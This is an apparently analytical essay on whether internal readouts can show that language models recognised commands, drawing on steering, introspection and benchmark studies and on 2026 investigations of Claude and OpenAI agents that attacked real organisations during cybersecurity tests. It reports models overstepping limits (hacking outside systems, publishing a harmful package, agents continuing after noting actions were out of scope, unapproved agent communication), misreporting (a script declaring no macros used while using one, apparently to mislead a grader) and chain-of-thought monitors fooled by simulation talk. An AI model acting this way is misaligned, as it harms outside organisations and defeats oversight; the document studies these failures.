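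A training experiment gives some independent support. The researchers trained OpenWAM to make the requested object easier to decode, without showing it how to carry out the new instructions. Its average success on a benchmark of changed instructions rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. At the layer they report, the instruction signal grew from 3.4 to 14.1 in size while keeping nearly the same direction, and the component associated with the habit shrank only from 26.1 to 22.9. The training appears to have strengthened an existing signal rather than created a new one.

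Greater attention to the instruction doesn't seem to explain success, at least in OpenWAM. The share of attention on the words that differed between instructions had no detectable relation to success, and it fell by about a fifth in the version with 50,000 updates.

### Harmful requests and known answers

Language models show a similar split between recognising that a request is harmful and refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found one direction in the models' internal states for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model will refuse it. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless requests as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing their judgement of the request. Some jailbreaks, and training a model to accept harmful requests, weakened the refusal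 signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact.

This is good evidence that a model can represent a request's harmfulness separately from its own response, so a model that complies with a harmful request may still have represented it as harmful. But harmfulness is a property of the content. A request for a weapon is harmful whether the user makes it or asks for a translation of an email containing it. The harmfulness direction therefore can't show that the model represented the request as addressed to itself.

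*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable gap for factual questions. In nine instruction-tuned models, 16% to 47% of wrong answers came after the model had given at least a 20% probability to words that begin a correct answer. These figures overstate how often the models had the answer available, because in about four-fifths of these cases the model's first word did fit a correct answer and the rest went wrong. For example, when a model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith", the probability on "Adam" may have been for Levine from the start. Cases in which the first word was wrong are more convincing, and they made up 2.9% to 10.2% of all wrong answers. The finding is also about facts, so it is only an analogy for commands.

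### Three cases from audits of Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe three cases in which a Claude model's output seemed to conflict with what the model had registered. In each case, an autoencoder translated the model's activations into words.

The first is the source of the macro example. In that training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite the ban. The script also defined the variable `No_macro_used=True` at the top. The autoencoder's descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a presumed grader, though the model wrote nothing about a grader or a trick in its own output.

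The variable is better evidence of recognition than the descriptions are. A model that hadn't registered the ban would probably not have denied breaking it, and anyone can check that the line is there. The descriptions add a motive, which nobody can read from the script. Since the line is at the top, the model may have written it as a statement of intent and then failed to follow it. It may also have misjudged what counts as a macro. The descriptions are evidence against both explanations, but a verbaliser given a trace of the ban, the macro and the variable might well produce a story about cheating from those alone.

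The researchers' second check used a different model and task, so the motive in the macro case remains an inference. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the odd-number request, which it usually answered with an even number when the system prompt rewarded even numbers. The descriptions mentioned the reward and also indicated that the model suspected an alignment evaluation and was still undecided between an odd and an even answer.

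Here the researchers could intervene, and steering the model with descriptions edited from "reward" to "penalty" made odd answers much more common. They also used this method to change the planned rhyme in a couplet from "rabbit" to "mouse", but the steering vector might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, since the edited description contained it. The number experiment is less open to this objection, because the edit only replaced a reward for even numbers with a penalty. Increasing the reward in the formula also produced more even answers.

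Both results support the claim that the model used the reward information. They don't show that the request for an odd number was still active when the model answered with an even one. Turning the reward into a penalty gives the model a reason to choose odd numbers even if the request is no longer active. A better test would edit the descriptions to say that the reward doesn't depend on whether the number is odd or even. If the model then went back to choosing odd numbers, the request would be the most likely cause. The experiment also didn't test the role of the suspected evaluation.

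In the third case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its system prompt had said that users couldn't see the tool's output and that the model should report results accurately.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and went back to that answer afterwards. The descriptions mentioned deception and error only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

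They checked this with an attribution graph, which maps the influences behind an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem. When it answered, it attended to both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly to its own. A feature for "ends in 92" was active at the tool's output but had less influence on the answer. This explanation is the best supported of the three because a separate method found the early calculation and traced its effect on the answer.

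The graph supports the part of the explanation about numbers, but it doesn't show whether the model represented its answer as a misreport. If the researchers held the attention weights fixed, as is usual for such graphs, it also can't explain why the model favoured its own result. It's also unclear whether the model disobeyed. It used the tool and gave the user the right answer, so whether it reported the results accurately depends on whether "results" means the solution or the tool's output.

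### An influence that may not have mattered

All three readouts mention something that could have influenced the model (a grader, a reward or an earlier calculation), but this does not establish that it changed the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood tested this distinction on two publicly released autoencoders, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model.

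Sood put survey questions to each model twice, once as written and once with an influence added, such as a claim that most people had chosen option C. Sood counted a case as swayed if the answer changed to the option that the influence favoured. The verbaliser described the activation at the end of the influenced prompt, and a simple classifier made predictions from the words of the description. In one set of tests, the classifier predicted the direction of the influence with an AUROC of 0.814, the model's answer with 0.992, and whether the influence had changed the answer with 0.601.

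| How well each source predicts that the answer changed (AUROC) | Description | Answer alone | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona with a stated preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| Claim about the most popular option | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

The descriptions were no better than the model's answer alone. The linear probe used the same activations as the verbaliser, so in the second test those activations contained much more relevant information than the descriptions did. This doesn't show that the model represented the fact that its answer had changed, because a probe could also do well by detecting the model's uncertainty about the question, which makes its answer easier to change.

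Sood suggests that training does not reward the verbaliser for reporting whether an influence worked. Adding a true sentence about whether it worked to the descriptions helped the reconstructor no more than adding a false one. The project is one person's work on two smaller autoencoders. The results were less clear on another dataset, where the descriptions predicted the change with an AUROC of 0.829 to 0.920, but that dataset had only 32 distinct claims, which may have made the task easier.

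Another of Sood's tests gives reason for caution about using language models to grade descriptions. He added a distinctive word to every description from a swayed case and asked a language model to pick the swayed case from each pair. The judge could have scored 100% by noticing the word, but it scored 43.0% for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma, where guessing would give 50%. So if a judge finds no mention of a command in a description, it may have missed one.

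If a description of a macro-free script mentions both the ban on macros and the plain code, an investigator still doesn't know whether the ban is why the script has no macros. The most direct way to find out is to run the model again without the ban, the same method Sood used to label his cases.

### Evidence for each of the four outcomes

Rerunning the prompt without the ban on macros helps most when the original script complies. If the new script has no macros either, the model may still have recognised the ban but had no need to act on it. When the original script breaks the ban, rerunning helps less, and the investigator depends more on a readout that can distinguish a direct command from a quoted one. In the table, "a tested readout" means one that has made this distinction correctly on similar prompts.

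| Outcome | What happened | Evidence that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised and obeyed | The model took the ban as a command and left out macros because of it | Macros return when researchers delete the sentence, when they move it into a quoted email, and when they remove the model's representation of the ban |
| Recognised but not obeyed | The model took the ban as a command and used a macro anyway | A tested readout is positive on this run, and strengthening the ban's representation or weakening a competing one removes the macros |
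| Not recognised, but the output complies | The script has no macros for some other reason | A tested readout is negative, and deleting the sentence changes nothing or the sentence works just as well inside a quoted email |
| Neither recognised nor obeyed | The model missed the ban or took it as meant for someone else | A tested readout is negative on this run but positive on similar runs where the ban controlled the output, and stating the command more clearly removes the macros |

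## When the command is to think, or not to think, of something

The output can't show whether a model obeyed the command "Think about bread while you copy this sentence," because the model should write the same sentence either way. Compliance takes place in the activations, so detecting it requires a readout of them. By contrast, anyone can check whether a model followed a command about macros by searching the script it wrote.

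Such commands are artificial, but they make a clean test. The copied words are the same in every version of the prompt, so any difference in the activations at those words must come from the rest of the prompt.

### Whose thinking counts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to write out a sentence and told them either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. Lindsey measured the cosine similarity between the activation at each written token and a direction for the word. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

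Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The gap usually appeared in the second half of the network. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded to baseline by the last layer, where it could have had almost no effect on the output. In the Claude 3 models, it was still above baseline at that layer. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on 14 open models, the smallest with 270 million parameters, and found a similar pattern.

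Some of Lindsey's variations are directly relevant to recognition. Opus 4.1 responded to "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" much as it did to a direct instruction, and a threat of punishment had the opposite effect. When Lindsey changed the condition to "If *I* think about aquariums while you write the sentence", the gap between the reward and punishment versions shrank or disappeared. The gap was also small or absent for plain remarks such as "I don't often think about aquariums".

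The two conditional prompts have nearly the same words, but only one of them concerns the model's own thinking. An instruction quoted in an email raises the same problem of whether the text applies to the model, and in this experiment the activations did depend on that. However, the result is an average over many prompts, so it doesn't give an error rate for a single run. Lindsey also warns that the effect may not require introspection, and suggests that it probably uses much the same mechanisms as talking about a concept.

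*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports similar experiments with the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word was "orange" at several layers, and other layers gave "thoughts", "imagine" and "focused". So the readout contained both the topic and words describing what the model had to do with it.

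In another example, the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. The readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven", although neither number appears in the prompt or the copied sentence. This is better evidence of compliance than the appearance of "orange", because the model had to compute the answer and anyone can check that it is right.

### Twenty-five open models

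*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) turned Lindsey's experiment into a benchmark. The researchers tested 25 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ranging from 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. In each prompt, they asked the model to copy one of 50 neutral sentences exactly and added an instruction about one of 10 concepts, such as bread, denim or volcanoes. They discarded trials in which the model copied the sentence poorly.

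For each concept and layer, they computed a direction

$$c_\ell = h_\ell(\text{bread}) - \frac{1}{99}\sum_{w} h_\ell(w),$$

where $h_\ell(w)$ is the activation at the last token of "Tell me about $w$" and the sum runs over 99 unrelated words. The subtraction removes what all such prompts have in common. The researchers then scaled the direction to a length of 1, projected the activation at each copied token onto it and averaged over the sentence.

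Most of the measures express a change in this average as an effect size,

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean with the instruction} - \text{mean without it}}{\text{standard deviation without it}}.$$

If the projection for "bread" averages 10 without an instruction, with a standard deviation of 2 across sentences, and rises to 26 after "Think about bread", then $d'$ is 8, which is about the median for the 25 models.

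| What the researchers measured | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Rise after "think about" the concept | 0.74 | 16.06 |
| Fall below the no-instruction level after "do not think about" it | −0.35 | 1.45 |
| Agreement between four requested intensities and the projection (rank correlation) | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Concentration in the requested part of the sentence | −0.22 | 6.77 |
| Rise on the part of speech where it is weakest | −0.54 | 4.03 |
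| Concentration at a requested layer | −0.035 | 0.054 |

Most models could raise a concept on command and adjust its strength, but none could confine it to a named layer. The effect also extended beyond copying. Gemma 3 27B raised the requested concept while factoring polynomials, and its answers were no less accurate.

To get an overall score, the researchers put each of the six measures on a scale where 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control, take the geometric mean $G$, and report $S = 2G - 1$. Scores run from 0.059 for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.538 for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that got 1 on four measures and 0.5 on suppression and layer targeting would score $2 \times 0.25^{1/6} - 1 \approx 0.59$, so Llama's score is close to the most a model can get without those two abilities.

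Newer models don't score higher. In five of the seven model families, the newest model has the lowest score, and Llama 3.1 8B is one of the oldest and smallest models in the study. Lindsey likewise found that earlier, less capable Claude models tended to have a larger gap between the two instructions. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that newer models may exert control in a way these measures don't capture, but they don't test this.

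Their results for different stages of training make it harder to interpret the response as recognition of a command. The base versions of two Olmo models scored about 0.38, while the versions trained to follow instructions scored 0.42 and 0.40. Most of the response to "think about bread" therefore doesn't depend on that later training. A model that predicts text might represent bread more strongly simply because the text after such a sentence is often about bread.

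### Obeyed or never received

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) reports that after "Do not think about bread", the concept was about as detectable in most models as it was with no instruction. The median suppression score was 0.21. If the projections follow bell curves of equal width, this gives an AUROC of about 0.56 for distinguishing runs with the prohibition from runs with no instruction. Gemma 4 31B, at 1.45, was the only model that pushed a concept well below its no-instruction level.

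A low reading for "bread" therefore can't distinguish an obeyed command from one that the model never received. The benchmark gives a suppression score of 0.5 to a model that stops thinking about bread when told to and returns exactly to its usual level, but it would give the same score to a model whose software had deleted the instruction. Probes, the Jacobian lens and verbalisers missed the concept in most suppression trials, which may be the correct result if the model was no longer representing it.

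The choice of measure may hide some of the difference. A projection is the length of the activation multiplied by its cosine similarity to the direction. An activation of length 100 with a cosine of 0.10 has a projection of 10, and so does one of length 80 with a cosine of 0.125. Kowalski and colleagues found that in the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the cosine was above its usual level after the prohibition, but the activations were relatively shorter, which brought the projection back towards normal. This may help explain why Lindsey, who used only the cosine, often found the word above baseline even after "don't think".

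Gurnee and colleagues also found that telling a model to ignore a target brought it to the top of the Jacobian lens's readout more often than giving no instruction, though much less often than telling the model to think about it. With no instruction, the target almost never reached the top. "Don't think about" suppressed the target less well than "ignore". In one case where the model failed to suppress a thought, the word "damn" appeared in the readout, which suggests that the model had registered both the prohibition and the failure.

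The benchmark also lacks a prompt that mentions bread without giving an instruction about it. Gurnee and colleagues found that merely mentioning a concept can raise its level almost as much as an explicit instruction to focus on it. If this holds for the open models, a return to the usual level under "do not think about bread" would be evidence that the prohibition worked, because it must have counteracted the effect of naming bread. If a mention has little effect on them, a model that processed the prohibition but did not act on it could also show the usual level.

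### Bread and the avoidance of bread

A commenter on *measuring activation control in llms*, a LessWrong post by Kowalski and colleagues about their benchmark, objected that the benchmark might be measuring the wrong thing. To obey an instruction not to think about bread, a model plausibly needs an AVOID(bread) state, which might have a very different direction from TOPIC(bread), the ordinary representation of bread as a subject. Similarly, a request to think about bread at intensity 4 might produce a representation of the request rather than just a stronger TOPIC(bread). A readout aimed at TOPIC(bread) would then find nothing, even though the instruction was still present in another form.

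The researchers agreed that this was possible, but said that holding such a representation fit the spirit of what they wanted to measure. They thought it would take more fine-grained tasks to separate the possibilities. The commenter replied that the results might then show only that different prompts induce different representations, which is a weaker claim than control. The researchers didn't see a clear difference, since the models' representations did depend on what the instruction asked for.

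That part of the disagreement is mostly about the word "control". The commenter's original point matters more for verifying recognition, because an investigator wants to find the instruction and not just its topic. Different prompts almost always produce different activations, so the prohibition should leave some trace at the copied words. Nobody has established whether that trace has a consistent direction or whether the model uses it.

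Evidence on separate directions is mixed. *StateSwap* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with instructions framed around either supporting or eliminating an option. The activations for the two framings overlapped in the early layers and were clearly separate in the middle ones, so a model can represent the same options differently depending on what it has to do with them. But the exclusion vectors from Stolfo and colleagues often pointed towards the forbidden word.

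In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) compared five versions of each prompt. For example, one version asked only for a description of an arctic environment, and the other four added an instruction to include a white bear, not to mention one, not to allude to a large white arctic mammal, or not to mention flowers. Probes recovered the concept best when the prompt asked for it, somewhat less well when the prompt prohibited it, and far less well when it was absent.

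The two studies read different tokens, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the benchmark. Kowalski and colleagues used only the copied words. Some of Ramnauth and Scassellati's averages included the prompt, where the words "white bear" appear, so their probes may have partly detected the name. When the researchers read only the last token, the effect of the prohibition peaked in the first few layers and then faded. They also probed for the concept itself, so the results can't show whether avoiding it has its own direction.

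### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could combine the benchmark's copying task with the kinds of control used by Lindsey and by Ramnauth and Scassellati. The table gives the readings we would expect at the copied words if the commenter is right.

| Sentence added to the copying task | Reading for "bread" | Reading for "avoid bread" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Low |
| "Think about bread" | High | Low |
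| "I often think about bread" | Possibly raised | Low |
| "Do not think about flowers" | Low | Low |
| "Do not think about bread" | Low | High |

To find a candidate direction, they could compare prohibitions that differ only in the concept:

$$a = \bar h(\text{do not think about bread}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar h(\text{do not think about } k),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation over the copied words and $k$ runs over $K$ other concepts. The subtraction removes whatever all prohibitions share. The researchers would also remove any part of $a$ that lies along the ordinary direction for bread, then test the result on new sentences and new wordings of the prohibition. If "I often think about bread" scored as high as the prohibition, the direction would be tracking the word and not the instruction to avoid it.

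The readings should cover each copied word separately. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found that a forbidden concept rebounds immediately after the instruction, and that the rebound is stronger when longer or related text follows. An average over the whole sentence could hide such a change.

A reliable reading would show that the prohibition is present, but not that it keeps bread out of later computation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) provides a template for testing this, using a command about output. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word. The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when it had initially given that word a probability below 0.2, and in 44% when the probability had been at least 0.8.

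Rana then patched activations from a run without the prohibition into the run with it. In cases where the model had obeyed, patching the late layers raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38, while patching the early layers had no effect. Attention to the instruction poorly predicted whether the model obeyed, since the forbidden word received more attention than "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

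For the copying task, researchers would remove the "avoid bread" direction at the copied words and measure the projection for bread in later layers. If that direction suppresses the concept, the projection should rise to the level produced by a bare mention. Removing a random direction, or the "avoid flowers" direction, should not have this effect. The test requires a model in which a bare mention raises the projection, because otherwise there is nothing to suppress. Researchers would also have to intervene at every copied word, and probably at several layers, since attention can retrieve the prohibition from the prompt at each step.

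## What internal evidence added in the 2026 investigations of unauthorised actions

Researchers can run as many versions of the prompt "Do not think about bread" as they need. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had the harder task of working out what their models had understood during long runs that had already affected real organisations.

On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into another machine and find secret information. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic said that Claude had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. The LessWrong post *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* questioned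 this defence, arguing that it is unclear what a model believes when its reasoning is motivated.

By September, Anthropic had largely accepted that view. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth incident and concedes that the company should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

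None of the four prompts listed the systems in scope or limited where the model could search, so the models had no command to stay inside the exercise that they could have recognised or overridden. The investigators were asking whether a model had recognised a *situation*, that the systems were real and belonged to outsiders. This raises the same problem as recognising a command, because knowing now that the systems were real doesn't show what the model had registered at the time.

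### What the models wrote and how they answered questions

The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package on a public repository. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. To find out whether it could have recognised that the internet was real, the researchers showed each tool output from the run separately to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the run.

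In another incident, an unreleased research model showed a smaller gap. It spent a long stretch of its run testing whether the internet was real and concluded that the internet was a replica. In its reasoning, the model treated 31% of the evidence from that stretch as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy that judged each item separately treated 66% that way.

These comparisons show that the models could recognise the evidence when asked, and that something about the run changed how they described it. They don't show whether the models registered the evidence correctly during the run and then explained it away, or misread it from the start. Misreading it could be an honest mistake because, as Anthropic mentions, many training environments really are simulations, so a model may lean towards thinking it is in one whenever it is unsure.

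The researchers also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. By action 250 of almost 1,900, the figure had dropped to about 15%, and it later fell almost to zero. It rose again to about 40% after the software condensed the long context into a summary. The high early figure is the best sign that the model could recognise the risk when it chose the plan, although the question may have prompted the thought.

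The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time by default and 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note. In the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, the model usually said it had permission to access a real company's system. When the researchers asked who had granted this permission and whether it covered such a system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. An investigator who had stopped at the model's first answer would have reported that it sincerely believed it was authorised.

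### What the activations added

Anthropic used its natural language autoencoders and a second readout, the template lens (T-lens), to look for a mismatch between the models' statements and their internal states. For each word, the T-lens takes the average activation just before that word in a large collection of text and measures how closely a new activation resembles this average. For example, an activation close to the average for "perhaps" gets a high score for "perhaps".

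| Text examined | Readout and signal | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5's statements that the environment was simulated | T-lens, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| Mythos 5's actions accompanied by such statements | Autoencoder, "this is real" | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None reported |
| Mythos 5's answers that it was doing no harm | Autoencoder, rationalising | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None reported |
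| The research model's reasoning during the run | Autoencoder, rationalising | A consistent signal at one point | No sign of hidden doubts elsewhere |
| The research model's answers that it would not attack a real target, after which it carried on | Autoencoder, rationalising | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal in answers that accepted the targets were real and stopped |

Anthropic doesn't say which layers the activations came from, although an autoencoder's descriptions can depend on the layer. The company reports no analysis of activations for the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6.

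The T-lens result is a difference of 3.4 percentage points on sentences that contained no hedging, so the readout wasn't just picking up a written "probably". But people often hedge claims about whether something is simulated, so a model's activations on such a claim might resemble those that precede "probably" even if the model had no doubts. The matched text would rule this out only if it also consisted of debatable claims, and the assessment doesn't describe that text.

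The second row comes closest to showing that Mythos 5 had recognised its situation. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, while the autoencoder's description was that a real checkout page had loaded. The researchers excluded passages where the surrounding text contained the word "real" or doubts about the simulation, since the autoencoder might have picked up the word from there. However, "real" could mean only that the page worked and wasn't a placeholder, which a model could represent while still treating the whole internet as a replica.

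The verbaliser may also have supplied "this is real" itself. If it began as a copy of Mythos 5, as in Anthropic's published method, it may be able to tell, as the fresh copies could, that an output came from a real system.

Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, which could serve as a control because every claim in it that the environment is simulated is true. If the autoencoder also described the systems as real for about 19% of those claims, investigators could infer nothing about hidden knowledge from the incident's figure. If the rate were close to zero, the 44 cases would be much harder to dismiss.

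For the rationalisation signals, the researchers required at least ten tokens with such a signal in at least three of five autoencoder samples. This guards against a single odd description. But Anthropic points out that in these answers the model was arguing that its situation was simulated and that it could carry on, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just summarise the text.

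The comparison with answers in which the research model stopped doesn't remove that difficulty, because those answers contained no argument for carrying on. The assessment also doesn't give the size of the comparison group. Suppose it consisted only of the 15 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack a real target and then didn't continue. At a rate of 10 in 210, the chance of finding no signal in the whole group would be

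$$\left(1-\tfrac{10}{210}\right)^{15} \approx 0.48,$$

so its absence would mean very little.

Anthropic calls the white-box results on Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" of a mismatch. It says that autoencoders can produce made-up content and that single-word scores are hard to interpret. It gives more weight to cases in which both tools indicate similar concepts. This is reasonable, but both tools read the same activations, so the same misleading cue can affect both.

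A more serious gap is that the assessment reports no experiment in which researchers changed an activation. They could have edited the description "the network is real" to "the network is simulated" and used it to steer the model at the relevant tokens, as in the odd-number experiment. If that had made Mythos 5 more willing to continue, or the opposite edit had made it stop, the result would have shown that the model was using the representation.

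### What editing the transcripts added

The investigators intervened on the text by resampling. They cut a transcript at a chosen action, changed something in it, and let the model continue it many times. This works like activation patching, except that it changes the model's input instead of its internal state.

The researchers first tested the July claim that Mythos 5 acted because it believed the internet was simulated. If so, evidence against the simulation should have made it more cautious. Just before the model committed to its plan, they added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine certificate information. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) stayed at about 45%.

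The model's written doubts therefore had little to do with what it did next. But when the researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of continuations, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. The model may carry on until it is nearly certain of doing harm, or it may have remained fairly confident that it was in a simulation while mentioning that the systems could be real. Resampling can't separate these explanations, because both predict the same actions. A tested readout of how strongly the model represented the systems as real might separate them.

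The research model had eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped, but when Anthropic's researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. When they replaced the company with an invented one, the rate fell to zero. The model stopped every time if they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. It never stopped if the statement said that the internet was simulated. With a neutral opening it stopped in 14% of cases, so inserting any text has some effect, but a small one compared with what the statement says.

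This is good evidence that conclusions written into the reasoning can control what this model does. It isn't evidence that the model's original conclusion accurately described its internal state, since the researchers supplied the replacement.

Resampling showed that prohibiting access changed Opus 4.7's behaviour far more than adding proof that its target was a real company. The model had already recognised, and written, that the company was real. With additional proof, it still engaged with the system in 67% of continuations, compared with 69% without the edit. When a banner on the outside system stated that access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was reading. A note in the user's turn prohibiting access reduced engagement to zero.

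The investigators also gave Mythos 5 an explicit command, which the original prompt had lacked. They inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model must not interact with any others. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. Without the reminder, it never stopped.

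The zero in the last condition could hardly be an accident, so it shows that the command had an effect. The decline is more interesting for the question of recognition. Three turns after the reminder, the model carried on in 60% of replays, even though the reminder was still in the context. It may have stopped treating the reminder as binding on its current plan, or it may have still treated it as binding but overridden it. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues because of what it has already been doing, which is compatible with either explanation.

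Anthropic doesn't report applying its readouts to these replays. The replays are much better suited to the purpose than the original transcript, because the command is known and its wording stays fixed while the outcome varies. Researchers could check whether descriptions of the activations still mention a limit on scope when the model continues, and whether the strength of that signal predicts stopping among replays with the same number of intervening turns.

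Resampling also has limits. The researchers didn't restart the runs from the beginning, so the model still had its earlier harmful actions in its context and may have continued partly because of them. In longer continuations, another Claude model invented the tool outputs, and language models graded most of the results. Among resampling results, Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions most, because a grader's bias should affect both conditions. But it says it generally trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than resampling or interpretability, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That seems hard to reconcile with the July error, which came from accepting the written reasoning as accurate.

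### Agents that noted the boundary and went on

In the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal cybersecurity test. The core of the attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unapproved communication channel.

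The investigators found that agents often recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was unintended or out of scope. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one agent that was considering using leaked credentials. The agent noted that this was potentially out of scope, arguably unauthorised and risky, but that it could still help achieve the goal, and continued. Some agents expressed ethical hesitation, but this rarely stopped them.

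This finding rests on text the agents wrote, not on their activations. It is still better evidence of recognition than Mythos 5's talk of a simulation, because the agents wrote a reason against what they then did. That sentence would not have helped a model that was only assembling excuses. Agents in Unfinished-Bench supplied the same kind of evidence when they restated a workplace rule before breaking it. But an agent that calls an action "potentially" out of scope may have been guessing at the limits of its task, so the passage doesn't establish that it was recalling a command.

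Agents that recognised malicious activity didn't always join in. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong version of the investigation, quotes an agent that identified another agent's activity as malicious and declined to take part. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* warns that two explanations sound plausible after the event, but neither has been shown to describe what caused the behaviour. One is that this agent understood the boundary and respected it, and the other is that the remaining agents understood it and cared more about succeeding.

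The essay's author had trained a transformer with about 600,000 parameters to add three-digit numbers. Linear probes recovered the digits of the answer perfectly, but some components that had seemed to explain the addition failed on new examples when the author patched activations between runs. The essay leaves open whether anyone could find an internal representation of the authorisation boundary in the Hugging Face agents, whether its strength would predict whether an agent stops, whether it would carry over to other wordings, tasks and models, and whether changing it would change the agent's behaviour.

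Outsiders can check only part of the record. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), beSpacific's repost of METR's account, says two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR (2026) did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims. Descriptions of OpenAI's report also conflict. The essay says the report reproduces the agent's reasoning about the credentials. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, another LessWrong post, says the report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning, unlike METR's.

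OpenAI plans to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring for future oversight, using software to check what a model writes while it reasons. This would suit agents that state their misgivings, but Anthropic's tests show how it can fail on a model like Mythos 5. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because talk of a simulation in the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning helped with the research model's transcript, where the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused.

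Journalists had been writing about what models "know" since the spring. In April, Transformer published *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, about Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the macro case. The headline added that the model tries to hide it. Transformer also reports that Mythos Preview seemed more aware than Opus 4.6 of being evaluated. That makes rule-breaking in tests harder to interpret, because a model may represent a rule accurately and still represent the situation as one where breaking it harms no one.

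### Independent checks and a newer test

METR has agreed to investigate the four Anthropic incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It does not appear to have published its findings by the end of November 2026. Two other METR publications from that autumn could be mistaken for these findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on a report that Anthropic wrote in August. METR's report of November 5 covered Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the investigation of the incidents. For now, only Anthropic has interpreted the autoencoder and T-lens results.

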